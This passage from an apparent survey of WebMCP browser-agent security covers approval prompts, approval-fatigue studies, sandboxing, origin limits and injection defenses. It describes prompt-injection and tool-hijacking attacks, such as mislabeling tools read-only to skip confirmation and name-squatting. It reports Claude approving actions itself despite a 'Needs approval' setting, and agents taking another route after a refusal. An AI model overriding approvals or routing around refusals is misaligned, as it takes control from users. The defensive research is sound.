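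Nahas (2025), in *Known Security Issues With WebMCP*, proposed more detailed approval for the MCP-B extension, which connected automatically to any page with tools, even one that a pop-up or redirect had opened. Nahas wanted the extension to ask the user before connecting, show the full list of tools when it asked, warn the user about any tool that appeared later, and let the user turn off individual tools. He also suggested letting users give an agent fewer permissions than they have themselves.

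The warning about new tools would appear when an attacker's script adds a tool partway through a visit, but also when an honest shopping app does. Turning off individual tools seems more useful, because the user doesn't have to recognise an attack. A customer who never wants an agent to cancel bookings could turn off `cancel_booking` once, but a script could still offer the same function under another name.

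### Confirming a single call

Chrome for Developers advises agent builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only label clearly shows that it doesn't. The consequential label is also meant to make an agent ask for approval. An agent that followed this advice would ask before calling `book_table` but not `find_table`.

This works only if the label is true. OpenAI's *Developer mode*, which covers MCP tools in ChatGPT, describes a similar rule. ChatGPT treats a tool without a read-only label as one that makes changes, and asks for confirmation by default. Google (2026) offers developers an example agent extension that always trusts WebMCP annotations, to show how they affect a tool. In either case, an attacker can avoid the request for confirmation by labeling a tool as read-only.

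An agent could ignore the labels and judge for itself what a tool does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and an MCP server and uses a language model to classify tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. The model reads each tool's name, description and input format. When Yan simulated rules that each blocked one type of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered this to 11%. Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and concluded that the classifier wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

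Basing the approval question on what the agent is about to send is safer, because the agent can see that a call to `book_table` contains a phone number even though it can't see what the tool does with it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks immediately before it shares sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task, and explains what it will send, where and why. If a tool requests information from outside the current page, ChatGPT asks the user to verify the request. At the clothes shop, this should give the user a chance to refuse to answer the question about pregnancy, whatever label the tool has.

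*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that confirmations usually rely on text that the model or the page controls, so an agent influenced by an attacker could misdescribe the action it asks the user to approve. Its alternative takes the action from the page's DOM and ties the approval to exactly that action. The browser checks the action again when sending it, so the page can't substitute another one while the user is reading. For a page tool, a browser could show and lock the inputs in the same way, but the DOM wouldn't show what the function will do with them.

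Coding agents already have this problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. In one case, the user had to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. A prompt to approve `book_table` is just as hard to judge, even if it displays the date and party size correctly.

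A remembered approval also covers later tool calls that the user hasn't seen. In OpenAI's developer mode, a user can have ChatGPT remember the approval of a tool for the rest of the conversation. If a customer does this after checking a booking for two people, ChatGPT could make the next booking for twenty without asking. OpenAI recommends remembering approvals only for applications that the user knows and trusts.

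### What ChatGPT, Chrome and Edge ask in practice

Chrome differs from the other two browsers in its first step. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini shows the user a plan for the whole task and starts when the user approves it. Once a task is under way, all three browsers ask the user to approve roughly the same kinds of action.

| Browser agent | Before it starts | During the task |
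|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's built-in browser | Permission to use the website | Confirmation before sharing personal information, buying, deleting data, changing account permissions or sending messages |
| Gemini in Chrome | Approval of a plan | Confirmation before sending messages, changing data, submitting forms, scheduling events or opening sites with highly sensitive data; the user may have to take over for payments, new accounts and terms of service |
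| Copilot in Edge | Permission to use the website, depending on the setting | Supervision when buying, booking, sending email or deleting calendar events; the user may have to take over on banking or email sites |

Some approval prompts are more dependable than others. According to Google's explanation, reproduced by 9to5Google, Chrome checks a fixed list to decide when to ask about sensitive sites, and it also asks before signing in with a saved password. For purchases and messages, the agent only "will try to pause". On its help page, Google lists buying something without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes and tells users they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

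Edge can also ask the user when a site seems unrelated to the agent's task. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes a second model that checks whether a site is relevant, and gives an example in which Edge stops to ask about Wikipedia. This check might catch an injection that sends the agent to an attacker's site. It is less likely to catch a malicious tool on the restaurant's own page, because the restaurant is relevant to the booking.

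Approval settings don't always work as users would expect. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Even with a "Needs approval" setting, the Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself, including creating an email draft. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. They found no way to stop this without blocking the tool altogether.

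ChatGPT's agent mode, which used a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without needing permission, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so elsewhere. These products change quickly, and agent mode is separate from the desktop app's built-in browser, so this example shows how settings can fail but should not be taken as a description of ChatGPT in December.

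### When the tool asks the user

A tool can also ask the user for something while it is running. The WebMCP draft had a function for this called `requestUserInteraction`. On 9 June, Brandon Walderman, posting as bwalderman (2026), proposed replacing it with `requestUserInput`, which has three modes:

- "Interactive" lets the page show its own dialog, such as a confirmation of the booking.
- "Form" passes a set of questions to the agent, which shows them to the user and returns the answers.
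- "URL" sends the user to a separate web address for sensitive steps such as signing in or paying.

The community group discussed these two days later, according to minutes from W3C. Alex Nahas said that MCP has similar modes so that users can enter credentials without giving them to the model. Walderman noted that the form mode doesn't fully achieve this, because the agent's software still handles the answers even if the model never reads them. Dominic Farolino was sceptical of both the form and URL modes, since a page can already open another tab. Walderman thought the URL mode would help when the browser runs on a server and the user follows along in a phone app.

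The group agreed to specify the interactive mode first and keep discussing the other two. It hadn't settled how an agent inside the page would learn that a tool was waiting for the user. Chrome's developer documentation still referred to the old function on 1 September.

These functions help an honest restaurant catch an agent's mistakes. If the agent has confused Friday with Saturday, a dialog from `book_table` gives the customer a chance to notice. The functions don't protect against a malicious tool, which can skip the question. Worse, it could use the dialog to ask for a card number on a page the customer trusts.

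### Approval settings that don't carry over

A tool's existing approval step may not apply when a browser agent calls the tool. TanStack's *WebMCP Tools*, the documentation for a library that developers use to build AI features into web apps, explains that developers can mark a tool with `needsApproval: true` to require approval through TanStack's own process. When a browser agent calls the tool through WebMCP, however, the browser runs the function directly, without going through that process.

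TanStack therefore refuses to register these tools with WebMCP. It doesn't convert the setting into an annotation because, as its documentation explains, annotations can't enforce approval. The refusal makes the tools less useful to browser agents, but seems better than quietly dropping a protection the developer asked for.

TanStack also tells developers to have the server check who the user is, what the user may do, and whether the request follows the business's rules. Google's *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* recommends enforcing authorization in the application and not relying on labels. For example, the restaurant's server could hold a large booking until the customer confirms it by email.

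### Approving a tool that has changed

The Agentic AI Foundation recommends that agents review a tool again if its identity or input format changes during a task. To detect such changes, an agent could store a hash of the approved definition and compare it with a new hash before each call.

*ETDI* adds signatures and version numbers to MCP tool definitions. The provider signs each definition with a private key. The user's MCP client checks the signature with the matching public key, which proves who signed the definition and that nobody has altered it since. The client then compares the definition with the one the user approved, and asks for approval again if the version number or the hash of the contents has changed. The signed definition lists the permissions the tool needs, so the user can see when an update requires more.

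Comparing hashes of a tool's definition would expose many changes that MCP clients might otherwise miss, but it wouldn't detect changes to the function's code. Suppose a customer approves `book_table` on Monday and the agent stores a hash of its name, description, input format and labels. On Tuesday, new code in the function also sends the customer's phone number to an advertiser. The hash is the same, so the agent doesn't ask for approval again.

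A hash of the function's code would detect that change, but not a change to a settings file that the function reads. Suppose the function has always looked up where to send bookings in such a file, and on Tuesday someone adds the advertiser's address to it. The function's code stays the same, and so does its hash. The agent could try to hash every script and file that the function uses, but it couldn't inspect the code on the restaurant's server. It would also have to ask the customer for approval after many routine updates to the site.

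The "Daily Wallpaper" example in *ETDI* has the same difficulty, because the provider changes the server's code but not the definition. *ETDI* proposes including a hash of the server's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. A provider could probably add a search of the user's documents without altering that contract. The tool's declared permissions offer more protection if the application enforces them, because the user approved only internet access and changes to the wallpaper.

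Signed definitions would also be weaker on a web page, where any script can read the restaurant's tool definitions. A compromised script could copy a signed definition and attach its own function, and the signature would still be valid. A browser would have to check the function as well, or at least identify which script registered it.

*ETDI* includes sample code but doesn't measure how many attacks the system stops or how often it interrupts users. The paper acknowledges that repeated approval needs careful design and that providers would have to manage keys securely. Many providers and clients would also have to adopt the system before it helped most users.

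### How people respond to repeated requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines *approval fatigue* as people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) warns that this fatigue can make MCP's recommendation to have people approve tool calls significantly less effective.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

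The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default. Still, the test environment alone can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which fits with real use. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, but a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

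The tasks in Yan's study are closer to those of a browser agent. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry each used one of three approval systems to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Approval system | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
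|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst, mainly because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan compared whole systems, so it isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Some of them also joined after random assignment had ended. In the second system, the model asked users about all seven unrequested actions, but they still approved 46% of them.

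Participants in Yan's study did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language. But the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The unrequested actions in that study also weren't attacks, and some were probably welcome. When the assistant asked about every action, 88% of participants let it call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling. People can evidently tell such actions apart when the prompt describes the consequence.

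*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. An agent that stops asking after ten approvals in a row could therefore be relying on approvals the user gave without reading the requests. The study also found that agents look for another route after a refusal. If a customer refuses a call to `book_table` because she no longer wants the table, the agent might click through the booking form instead.

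Automated reviewers don't get tired and can reduce successful attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with browser tools against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automated review. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer, but the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

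ChatGPT's built-in browser also uses automated review for page tools. Before each call, it checks the tool and the information the tool would receive. This review could flag a restaurant's request for the user's bank balance as unnecessary. It would have much more trouble detecting a tool that is described as part of the booking, asks for a name and phone number, and sends them to someone else.

People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently. Gemini's plan for a restaurant booking also lets the customer correct the date or party size. But the customer may approve the plan before the agent opens the restaurant's page, when neither of them knows which tools the page offers.

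## Sandboxing tool code and limiting which sites it reaches

A customer who approves a call to `book_table` has to trust code that neither she nor the agent can read. Isolation reduces the trust she needs by limiting what the code can reach. WebMCP already isolates tools from other websites. Researchers and companies have built stricter limits, some on the code and some on the agent, but these make page tools less useful.

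### What WebMCP already restricts

WebMCP works only on secure pages and ties each tool to one document. According to Google, a browser setting called a *permissions policy* controls which pages and frames can register tools. By default, only the page itself and frames from the same origin can, but the page can allow a frame from another origin by adding `allow="tools"` to the frame's HTML.

This permission lets a frame register tools but doesn't share them with the rest of the page. To share a tool, the site that registers it must list the allowed origins in an option called `exposedTo`. If the restaurant lists `partner.example`, the partner can use the tool from a frame in the restaurant's page, or from its own page when it embeds the restaurant's. Chrome for Developers warns that even a read-only tool can reveal information such as a user's favorite products. It advises sites to share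 such a tool only with sites they would give the data to directly.

The community group agreed on `exposedTo` in April, after a debate about defaults (minutes in W3C). Johann Hofmann wanted a frame's tools to be hidden by default from both the surrounding page and the agent. Yoav Weiss preferred to hide them only from other origins, and Chrome's later guidance matches his preference.

The agent therefore gets the frame's tools and the page's tools together. Khushal Sagar pointed out at the meeting that neither the frame nor the page controls how an agent mixes them. A frame with permission to register tools can influence the agent through its tool descriptions, even if no script outside the frame can see them. Hofmann worried that a frame might offer helpful tools at first and harmful ones later, and wanted the main page to stay in control. The group did not decide whether a page should be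 able to restrict which origins its frames share tools with.

### A payment frame and an advertising script on one page

Suppose the restaurant takes deposits. Its booking page has a payment form in a frame from `pay.example` and loads an advertising script from `ads.example`. Both come from other companies, but the browser treats them differently.

| | Payment form in a frame | Advertising script in the page |
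|---|---|---|
| Origin, as the browser sees it | `pay.example` | `restaurant.example` |
| Can read the booking form | No | Yes |
| Can read a card number typed into the payment form | Yes | No |
| Can register tools | Only if the restaurant adds `allow="tools"` | Yes |
| Can use the restaurant's tools | Only if the restaurant shares them with `pay.example` | Yes |

These rules stop the advertising script from accessing the card number and the payment company from accessing the restaurant's tools, but they don't stop the advertising script from accessing those tools. Lee and colleagues showed that a compromised script of this kind can change the list of tools the agent sees.

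Sharing a tool can even give the script more access. If the payment company shares a `pay_deposit` tool with `restaurant.example`, every script in the restaurant's page can call it, because `exposedTo` lists origins, not scripts. The group adopted `exposedTo` while discussing an issue about protecting tools from third-party scripts in the main page, but the option protects tools only from other origins.

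Browser makers have long treated the origin as a security boundary, and Chromium's *web platform security guidelines* name it as the one the project aims to defend. Scripts from the same origin can change each other's variables and functions, so a rule that applies to only some of them is hard to enforce.

Karlin (2025), in *Intent to Prototype*, proposed that Chrome block advertising scripts from using the location, camera or microphone access that a user has granted to a site. Rick Byers welcomed the idea as an extra layer of defense, but replied that "the only real security boundary on the page can be the frame boundary." A similar rule could block advertising scripts from registering tools, though it would probably work better against careless scripts than against an attacker who can tamper with the site's own code.

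The restaurant could instead move the advertising script into a frame, where WebMCP's rules would apply to it. This would suit a simple banner, but a script that measures how customers fill in the booking form would stop working because it needs access to the form.

### Running a model's code in a sandboxed frame

A frame can also isolate code that a model writes during a task. Cloudflare's *Browser integration* describes how its Code Mode does this. The site's developer chooses some functions, and the model gets a description of each. The model then writes a short JavaScript program that calls them, and the page runs the program in four steps:

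1. The page creates a hidden frame that may run scripts but has no other privileges. The browser treats it as a separate origin, so code inside can't read the page, its cookies or its stored data.
2. The page sends the program to the frame in a message.
3. When the program calls one of the chosen functions, the frame sends a message back. The page runs the function and returns the result.
4. The page removes the frame when the program finishes, fails or runs out of time. The default limit is 30 seconds.

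The frame also has a Content Security Policy that blocks outside resources by default, including images and requests to other servers. Developers can relax this policy, but Cloudflare warns that the program could then send out whatever the functions return.

For example, the restaurant could provide `find_table` and `get_reviews`. The model could write one program that checks every evening next week for a table for four, instead of making seven separate calls. If instructions injected into a review manipulated the model, its program still couldn't read the booking form or contact the attacker's server. This is much safer than `browser_execute`, which runs a model's code with access to the whole page.

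The chosen functions still run in the page with full access, so the frame doesn't protect against a malicious `find_table`. Code Mode also doesn't check inputs against the declared format while the program runs, so the developer has to. It excludes any tool that needs approval, because it can't pause the program to ask the user. If `book_table` requires confirmation, the restaurant has to offer it separately as an ordinary tool. Cloudflare gives no figures for how many attacks Code Mode stops or how much time it adds.

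A site could instead put an untrusted tool in the frame. An untrusted `book_table` tool, for example, would get a single function for submitting a date, time and party size. It couldn't look up the customer's earlier bookings or send her phone number to another company. But the restaurant would have to write the function that submits the booking, which would leave the tool little to do. The frame is better suited to code that compares or combines information than to code that mainly acts on the page.

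### Running MCP tools in a WebAssembly sandbox

MCP tools on servers are easier to isolate because they don't need a live page. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents SandScope, a system that tests such tools before anyone adopts them. It can run tools in WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that can access things outside themselves only if the software running them provides that access.

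SandScope gives a tool only selected environment variables and one folder of files. Environment variables are settings the system passes to a program when starting it, and they often include passwords for other services. SandScope also limits how much output it captures, and it blocks or controls network access by default.

Before the run, SandScope puts unique marker values in the variables, the files and the tool's inputs. It then searches for the markers in the parts of the output that a model would read. It can recognize a marker that the tool has split up or disguised with a simple encoding such as Base64, but not one that has been encrypted or summarized. A match shows that data reached the model, but a tool that produces no match may still be unsafe.

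The first test of SandScope used 30 small programs, some harmless and some with deliberate leaks or suspicious network behavior. SandScope found 16 of the 18 problems and raised no false alarms. It missed two programs that imitated malware contacting its operator, because their output contained no evidence of this. Only half of the programs ran in WebAssembly, and the others ran as ordinary programs without the same containment.

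SandScope worked less well on real software. It completed a basic scan of 35 out of 100 popular MCP projects, and most of the others failed to build or start. The median scan took 3.2 seconds, and the slowest 5% took more than 24 seconds, mainly because the software had to be built and started.

They then ran 33 of the 35 projects again with more tool calls and found markers in the output of 12. One tool returned a planted environment variable, as it might return a real password. Another only repeated an invalid project name in an error message, which is harmless. A third project had no traced marker in its output, but it tried to contact an outside server even though its description didn't mention network access.

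These results are better evidence for SandScope as a scanner than as a sandbox. Most of the real projects ran outside WebAssembly, and Tan and colleagues recommend running untrusted projects in another sandbox, such as a Docker container. SandScope also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest side effects. It would probably skip a tool called `create_booking`, although a customer has more to lose from that tool than from one that lists opening hours.

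### What a tool loses without the page

`book_table` couldn't work in a sandbox like SandScope's because it needs the date the customer has picked, the session that identifies her to the server, and the page where the booking will appear. Microsoft lists this shared state among the benefits of WebMCP. The central trade-off in isolating page tools is that a strict sandbox denies this access to malicious tools but also to legitimate ones. A sandbox without the session would also bring back the login problem that Alex Nahas built MCP-B to avoid.

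In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits recommends, at least as a short-term measure, running an agent's tools in a separate browser or a minimal sandboxed one, without the user's cookies, history or stored data. It acknowledges that the agent then can't use services the user has signed in to unless the user signs in again inside the sandbox, though access to those services is much of the reason people want such agents.

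Some tools lose much more function than others in a clean session, where the customer isn't signed in. Searching for a free table usually doesn't require an account, so `find_table` would lose little, but `cancel_booking` needs to identify the customer. An agent could search in a clean browser and ask the customer to sign in only when she wants to change something. *WebMCP-Phalanx* tries another approach, which leaves the tool in the page and monitors it while it runs.

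### Limiting the sites an agent may use

Another approach is to restrict the agent rather than the tool. The tool keeps its access to the page, but a manipulated agent has fewer sites to get data from or send it to. For this reason, Chrome for Developers advises that an agent deal only with sites relevant to its task.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, Google's design for limiting which sites an agent can reach. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant sites without seeing untrusted web content that could manipulate it. The agent can read all of these sites but act on only some of them.

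If a user asks Gemini to choose a restaurant from a review site and book a table, the review site could be read-only, while the restaurant's site would allow actions. Her email would be on neither the read-only list nor the list of sites that allow actions, so instructions injected into a review couldn't make the agent open it. Chrome's design also hides frames from unrelated origins, so the model wouldn't see an advertisement in one. If the model writes a web address, Chrome lets the agent open it only if the address is already known and public, since an invented address could contain private data. For tool calls, the design distinguishes reading from writing and checks whether each call suits the task.

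Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Parker says the company wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. He doesn't report how many attacks the restrictions stop or how often they block something the user wanted.

The full design still lets information move from any site the agent can read to any site where it can act. Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule based on which origins have supplied content to the conversation.

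| Origins that have supplied content | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

This rule would stop an injected review from making the agent send the customer's data to an attacker's site. But it would also stop the agent from opening the restaurant's site after reading the review site. Trail of Bits considers the rule flexible, which seems optimistic because people often use agents for tasks that involve several sites. Parker treats working across sites as a basic requirement, which makes Google's design more practical, though it leaves more room for leaks.

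Origin-based rules also miss third-party content that a script writes into the main page. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) recorded which script created or changed each element on 1,270 real webpages. Browsers attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. If the advertising script writes its text directly into the restaurant's page, the text remains even when Chrome hides unrelated frames.

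Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one page element at a time, so the text of an advertisement can't direct the agent to press a button elsewhere on the page. INTACT also asks the user before it acts on third-party content. In a test on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of injected attacks got past its planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. Each attack that got through could at most produce a request for the user's consent, but this protection is limited because people readily approve such requests. Isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

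INTACT was designed for links, buttons and forms, so the figures don't show how well it would handle page tools. Its recording code also runs in the page's JavaScript environment, where a hostile script could interfere with it.

### Checking what the agent sends

A list of permitted sites doesn't limit what the agent can do on each site. If a restaurant's site is on the list, the agent can cancel a booking there as easily as make one. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox that distinguishes between actions on the same site by checking the HTTP requests that the browser sends to the site's server.

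The researchers chose to regulate requests rather than clicks because a click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page. Blocking one route to a site doesn't work well either. When they stopped an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. But deleting an email or placing an order normally requires a particular request, no matter how the agent gets there.

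ceLLMate needs the site's developers to publish an *agent sitemap*, which lists the requests that matter for security and what each one does. The developers or another trusted party then write policies for these actions. In the paper's Amazon example, one policy allows the agent to view the cart, and another allows it to place an order up to a maximum price. A counter can limit the number of orders, so that an agent with a $50 limit can't place two orders for $49 each.

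When the user gives the agent a task, a language model chooses the smallest set of policies that covers it. The model receives the task and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so injected text can't influence the choice. The user confirms the policies, and a Chrome extension then checks each request against them and blocks requests to unrelated sites by default.

The team tested how well models choose policies on 209 shopping, travel and software-hosting tasks. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right policies in at least 94% of tasks in every category. They did worse when they also had to fill in details such as a maximum price, getting 81% to 97% of 32 shopping tasks right. In one case, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart, which would have let the agent add a sofa to the cart.

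To test the enforcement, the researchers wrote scripts that behaved like an agent under an attacker's full control. The user's task was to comment on an issue in GitLab or upvote it. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks the scripts tried, including stealing access tokens, deleting projects and giving the attacker access to the account.

Every one of those attacks required an action that the policy didn't allow, so the result confirms that the enforcement works, but not that 12 attacks chosen by a real opponent would fail. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate can't prevent the misuse of a permitted action. An agent allowed to comment on an issue could put private information in the comment, and an agent allowed to book a table could book the wrong one.

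The delay is small. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate.

| Entries in the sitemap | Time with ceLLMate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.94 seconds | 7.25% |
| 200 | 15.35 seconds | 10.1% |
| 300 | 16.02 seconds | 15% |

These times don't include the model's own thinking, which usually takes much longer, so users would hardly notice the difference. The bigger drawback is the work for websites. The researchers wrote a sitemap of 51 GitLab actions by hand, and developers would have to update such a list whenever a relevant part of the site changed. If the list is incomplete or wrong, the user has only the protection the agent already had. ceLLMate also can't check WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

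The team didn't test ceLLMate with page tools, but it should work fairly well with them because it checks requests regardless of what triggered them. If the policy allows only new bookings, ceLLMate would block the request when a `book_table` function secretly tries to cancel an old one. The tool could still use the live page and the customer's session, which it couldn't do in a WebAssembly sandbox.

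ceLLMate would be less reliable against a tool that steals data. Pages often need other servers to load properly, so each policy includes a list of permitted outside domains, and the list in the Amazon example includes Amazon's own advertising system. If the restaurant's list included `ads.example`, an attacker who had taken over the advertising company's server could still receive the customer's phone number there.

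## Tracking who registered a tool and screening its text

An agent could keep the customer's phone number from the advertising company by refusing to use that company's tools. WebMCP gives the agent no way to identify those tools, because the browser records a tool's origin but not the script that registered it. WebMCP-Phalanx, a system that Lee and colleagues published in August 2026, partly solves this problem. In this system, the browser tracks who controls each tool, and a separate language model checks the tool's text for prompt injections. Google recommends similar text checks to developers of WebMCP agents, but without the ownership record.

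### How WebMCP-Phalanx works

When a script registers a tool, the browser gives the script a credential that other scripts can't forge. Only a script with that credential can remove or overwrite the tool. If the restaurant has registered `book_table`, an advertising script that loads afterwards can't replace it with another tool. Chrome's abort signals already work similarly, since a script needs the right controller to remove a tool. Both protections fail if the site's own code leaks the credential or offers a function that removes tools on request.

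Developers also declare whether a tool should last for the whole session or only for the current view. Single-page applications normally update the browser's history when they switch views. WebMCP-Phalanx watches for these updates and removes the old view's tools.

While a tool runs, the browser monitors outgoing requests and changes to the page and compares them with what the tool's author declared. If they don't match, it lowers the tool's trust level and reports the mismatch to the agent along with the tool's result. By then the request has already gone out, so this doesn't protect the first customer whose agent calls the tool. The comparison may also be too crude. Lee and colleagues give the example of a read-only tool that violates its declaration by starting a network request, but a legitimate `find_table` has to contact the restaurant's server to find out which tables are free. The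 monitor can also attribute a page change to the wrong tool.

Checking the tool before it runs could prevent the first leak. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues) proposes analyzing a tool's code to find out what it does, such as how it uses the network, and then running it in a sandbox that enforces a policy. But the paper treats tools as separate programs, and a page tool that shares variables and functions with other scripts would be harder to analyze.

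WebMCP-Phalanx combines what the browser knows about a tool into one of three trust levels.

| Level | Which tools get it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Tools with a valid credential that have behaved as declared | The agent can use the tool directly |
| Yellow | Tools with a valid credential that declare they change something | A model first makes a light check of the text |
| Red | Tools without a valid credential, or whose behavior contradicted their declaration | The system quarantines or blocks the tool, and the browser may ask the user |

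At the restaurant, `find_table` would normally be green and `book_table` yellow. The browser asks the user only about red tools, to avoid tiring people with prompts.

The agent has a *privileged* model, which does the user's task and can call tools, and a *quarantine* model, which reads suspect text and has no access to tools. The quarantine model checks a tool's description and input format before the privileged model sees them, and checks the tool's result after a call. An injection that fools the quarantine model can't make it book or send anything, but can make it pass the text as safe. Page scripts can't see how the quarantine model reaches its decisions.

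Earlier defenses, including Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also separate the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted text. Lee and colleagues argue that these designs rely on the untrusted text already being identified. In their system, the browser's trust levels are supposed to identify it.

### What the tests found

The researchers ran WebMCP-Phalanx in a real browser, with a polyfill that followed the draft specification of 17 June. The attacker was again a compromised third-party script, and the researchers counted successes the same way as in their earlier paper. All the models in the agent were copies of the same language model, so any improvement came from the design and not from a stronger checker.

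Attacks that removed or overwrote a tool succeeded in all 20 runs without the credentials and in none with them. Every attempt to forge a credential failed. The browser applies this rule the same way each time, so 20 runs are not much stronger evidence than one. It matters more whether an attacker can avoid the rule altogether.

For prompt injections, the researchers added the defenses step by step and ran each version 80 times.

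| Defense | Successful injections in descriptions | Successful injections in results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust levels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| A fixed rule that strips out text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| The quarantine model | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The trust levels alone made almost no difference. The attacker's script had registered its tools in the ordinary way, so the tools had valid credentials and looked trustworthy. The levels also couldn't reflect injected text in a tool's result, because the browser assigned them at registration, before the result existed.

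Nearly all the protection against injections therefore came from the quarantine model. This is a problem because the design lets green tools skip that model. The malicious tools had valid credentials and the quarantine model stopped every injected description, so it must have been screening tools that gave the browser no grounds for distrust. A production version would probably need to check every tool's text, whatever its level, which would take more time and money.

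The stripping rule removes text without judging it. It did as well as the quarantine model on tool results, but replacing a result with a placeholder would make `get_reviews` useless. It did much worse on tool descriptions, because agents still called malicious tools whose names suited the task. When only the tool's name was varied, attacks succeeded in 0% to 70% of runs against the stripping rule, depending on the name, and in none against the quarantine model.

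Two injections in results got past the quarantine model, both because the agent called the attacker's tool before that model had any result to read.

Lee and colleagues report no significant loss of task success. Agents with the full defense completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack, and unprotected agents completed 61 of 80 with no attack. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, but with so few runs, a real loss of ten percentage points could also go undetected. Running the full defense on pages with no attacker would show more clearly how much it interferes with normal use, because any tool rejected there is a false alarm.

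Unprotected agents under attack completed 66 tasks, more than agents on clean pages. In the checkout task, the malicious tool's name happened to guide agents through more of the steps. The researchers conclude that studies of this kind should use runs without an attack as the baseline when measuring how much a defense reduces task completion.

### Text that outlasts its tool

A separate test showed that a tool can still influence an agent after being removed. A tool on one page returned an injection designed to cause a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs with no defense. When the system removed the tool between the two pages, the attack still succeeded in 70%, because the injected text remained in the agent's conversation history. In some of the other runs, the agent stopped and asked the user to confirm a transfer that nobody had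 requested.

The full system also stops trusting results a removed tool has already returned. With this addition, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed every task. The test used only about 20 runs per condition, but the finding matters for any agent that works through several pages, including one that doesn't use WebMCP-Phalanx. But a site would need to set each tool's lifetime carefully. If `find_table` belongs only to the search view, the agent might stop trusting the tool's list of free tables just as the customer is about to book one.

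### Checking every definition before the first call

An attacker who adapts to the text filter can still defeat it. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a rule that the agent may not call any tool until the system has checked everything the agent can see about every listed tool, including its name. They have not built or tested it.

The rule would close the timing gap, because the agent could no longer act on one tool while the quarantine model was still screening another. It wouldn't make the quarantine model more accurate. It would also delay the first call on every page and the first call after any change to the tools. Chrome's `waitForToolsUntil` could help by marking when a new view's tools are ready to check. The agent should probably also repeat the check when the user presses the Back button because, according to the *security privacy questionnaire*, the earlier page's tools become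 available again if the browser has kept that page in memory.

### Why a valid credential doesn't identify a script

A credential proves that a script registered a tool, but not which company wrote the script. If the advertising script registers a tool, it gets a credential from the browser on the same terms as the restaurant does. Names still go to whoever registers them first, so if the advertising script takes the name `book_table` before the restaurant does, the credential protects the attacker's tool and the restaurant can't remove it.

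WebMCP-Phalanx leaves browser extensions out of scope because they have different permissions from page scripts. It therefore offers no tested protection against the tools that extensions such as MCP-B and WebMCP Hub add to other people's pages.

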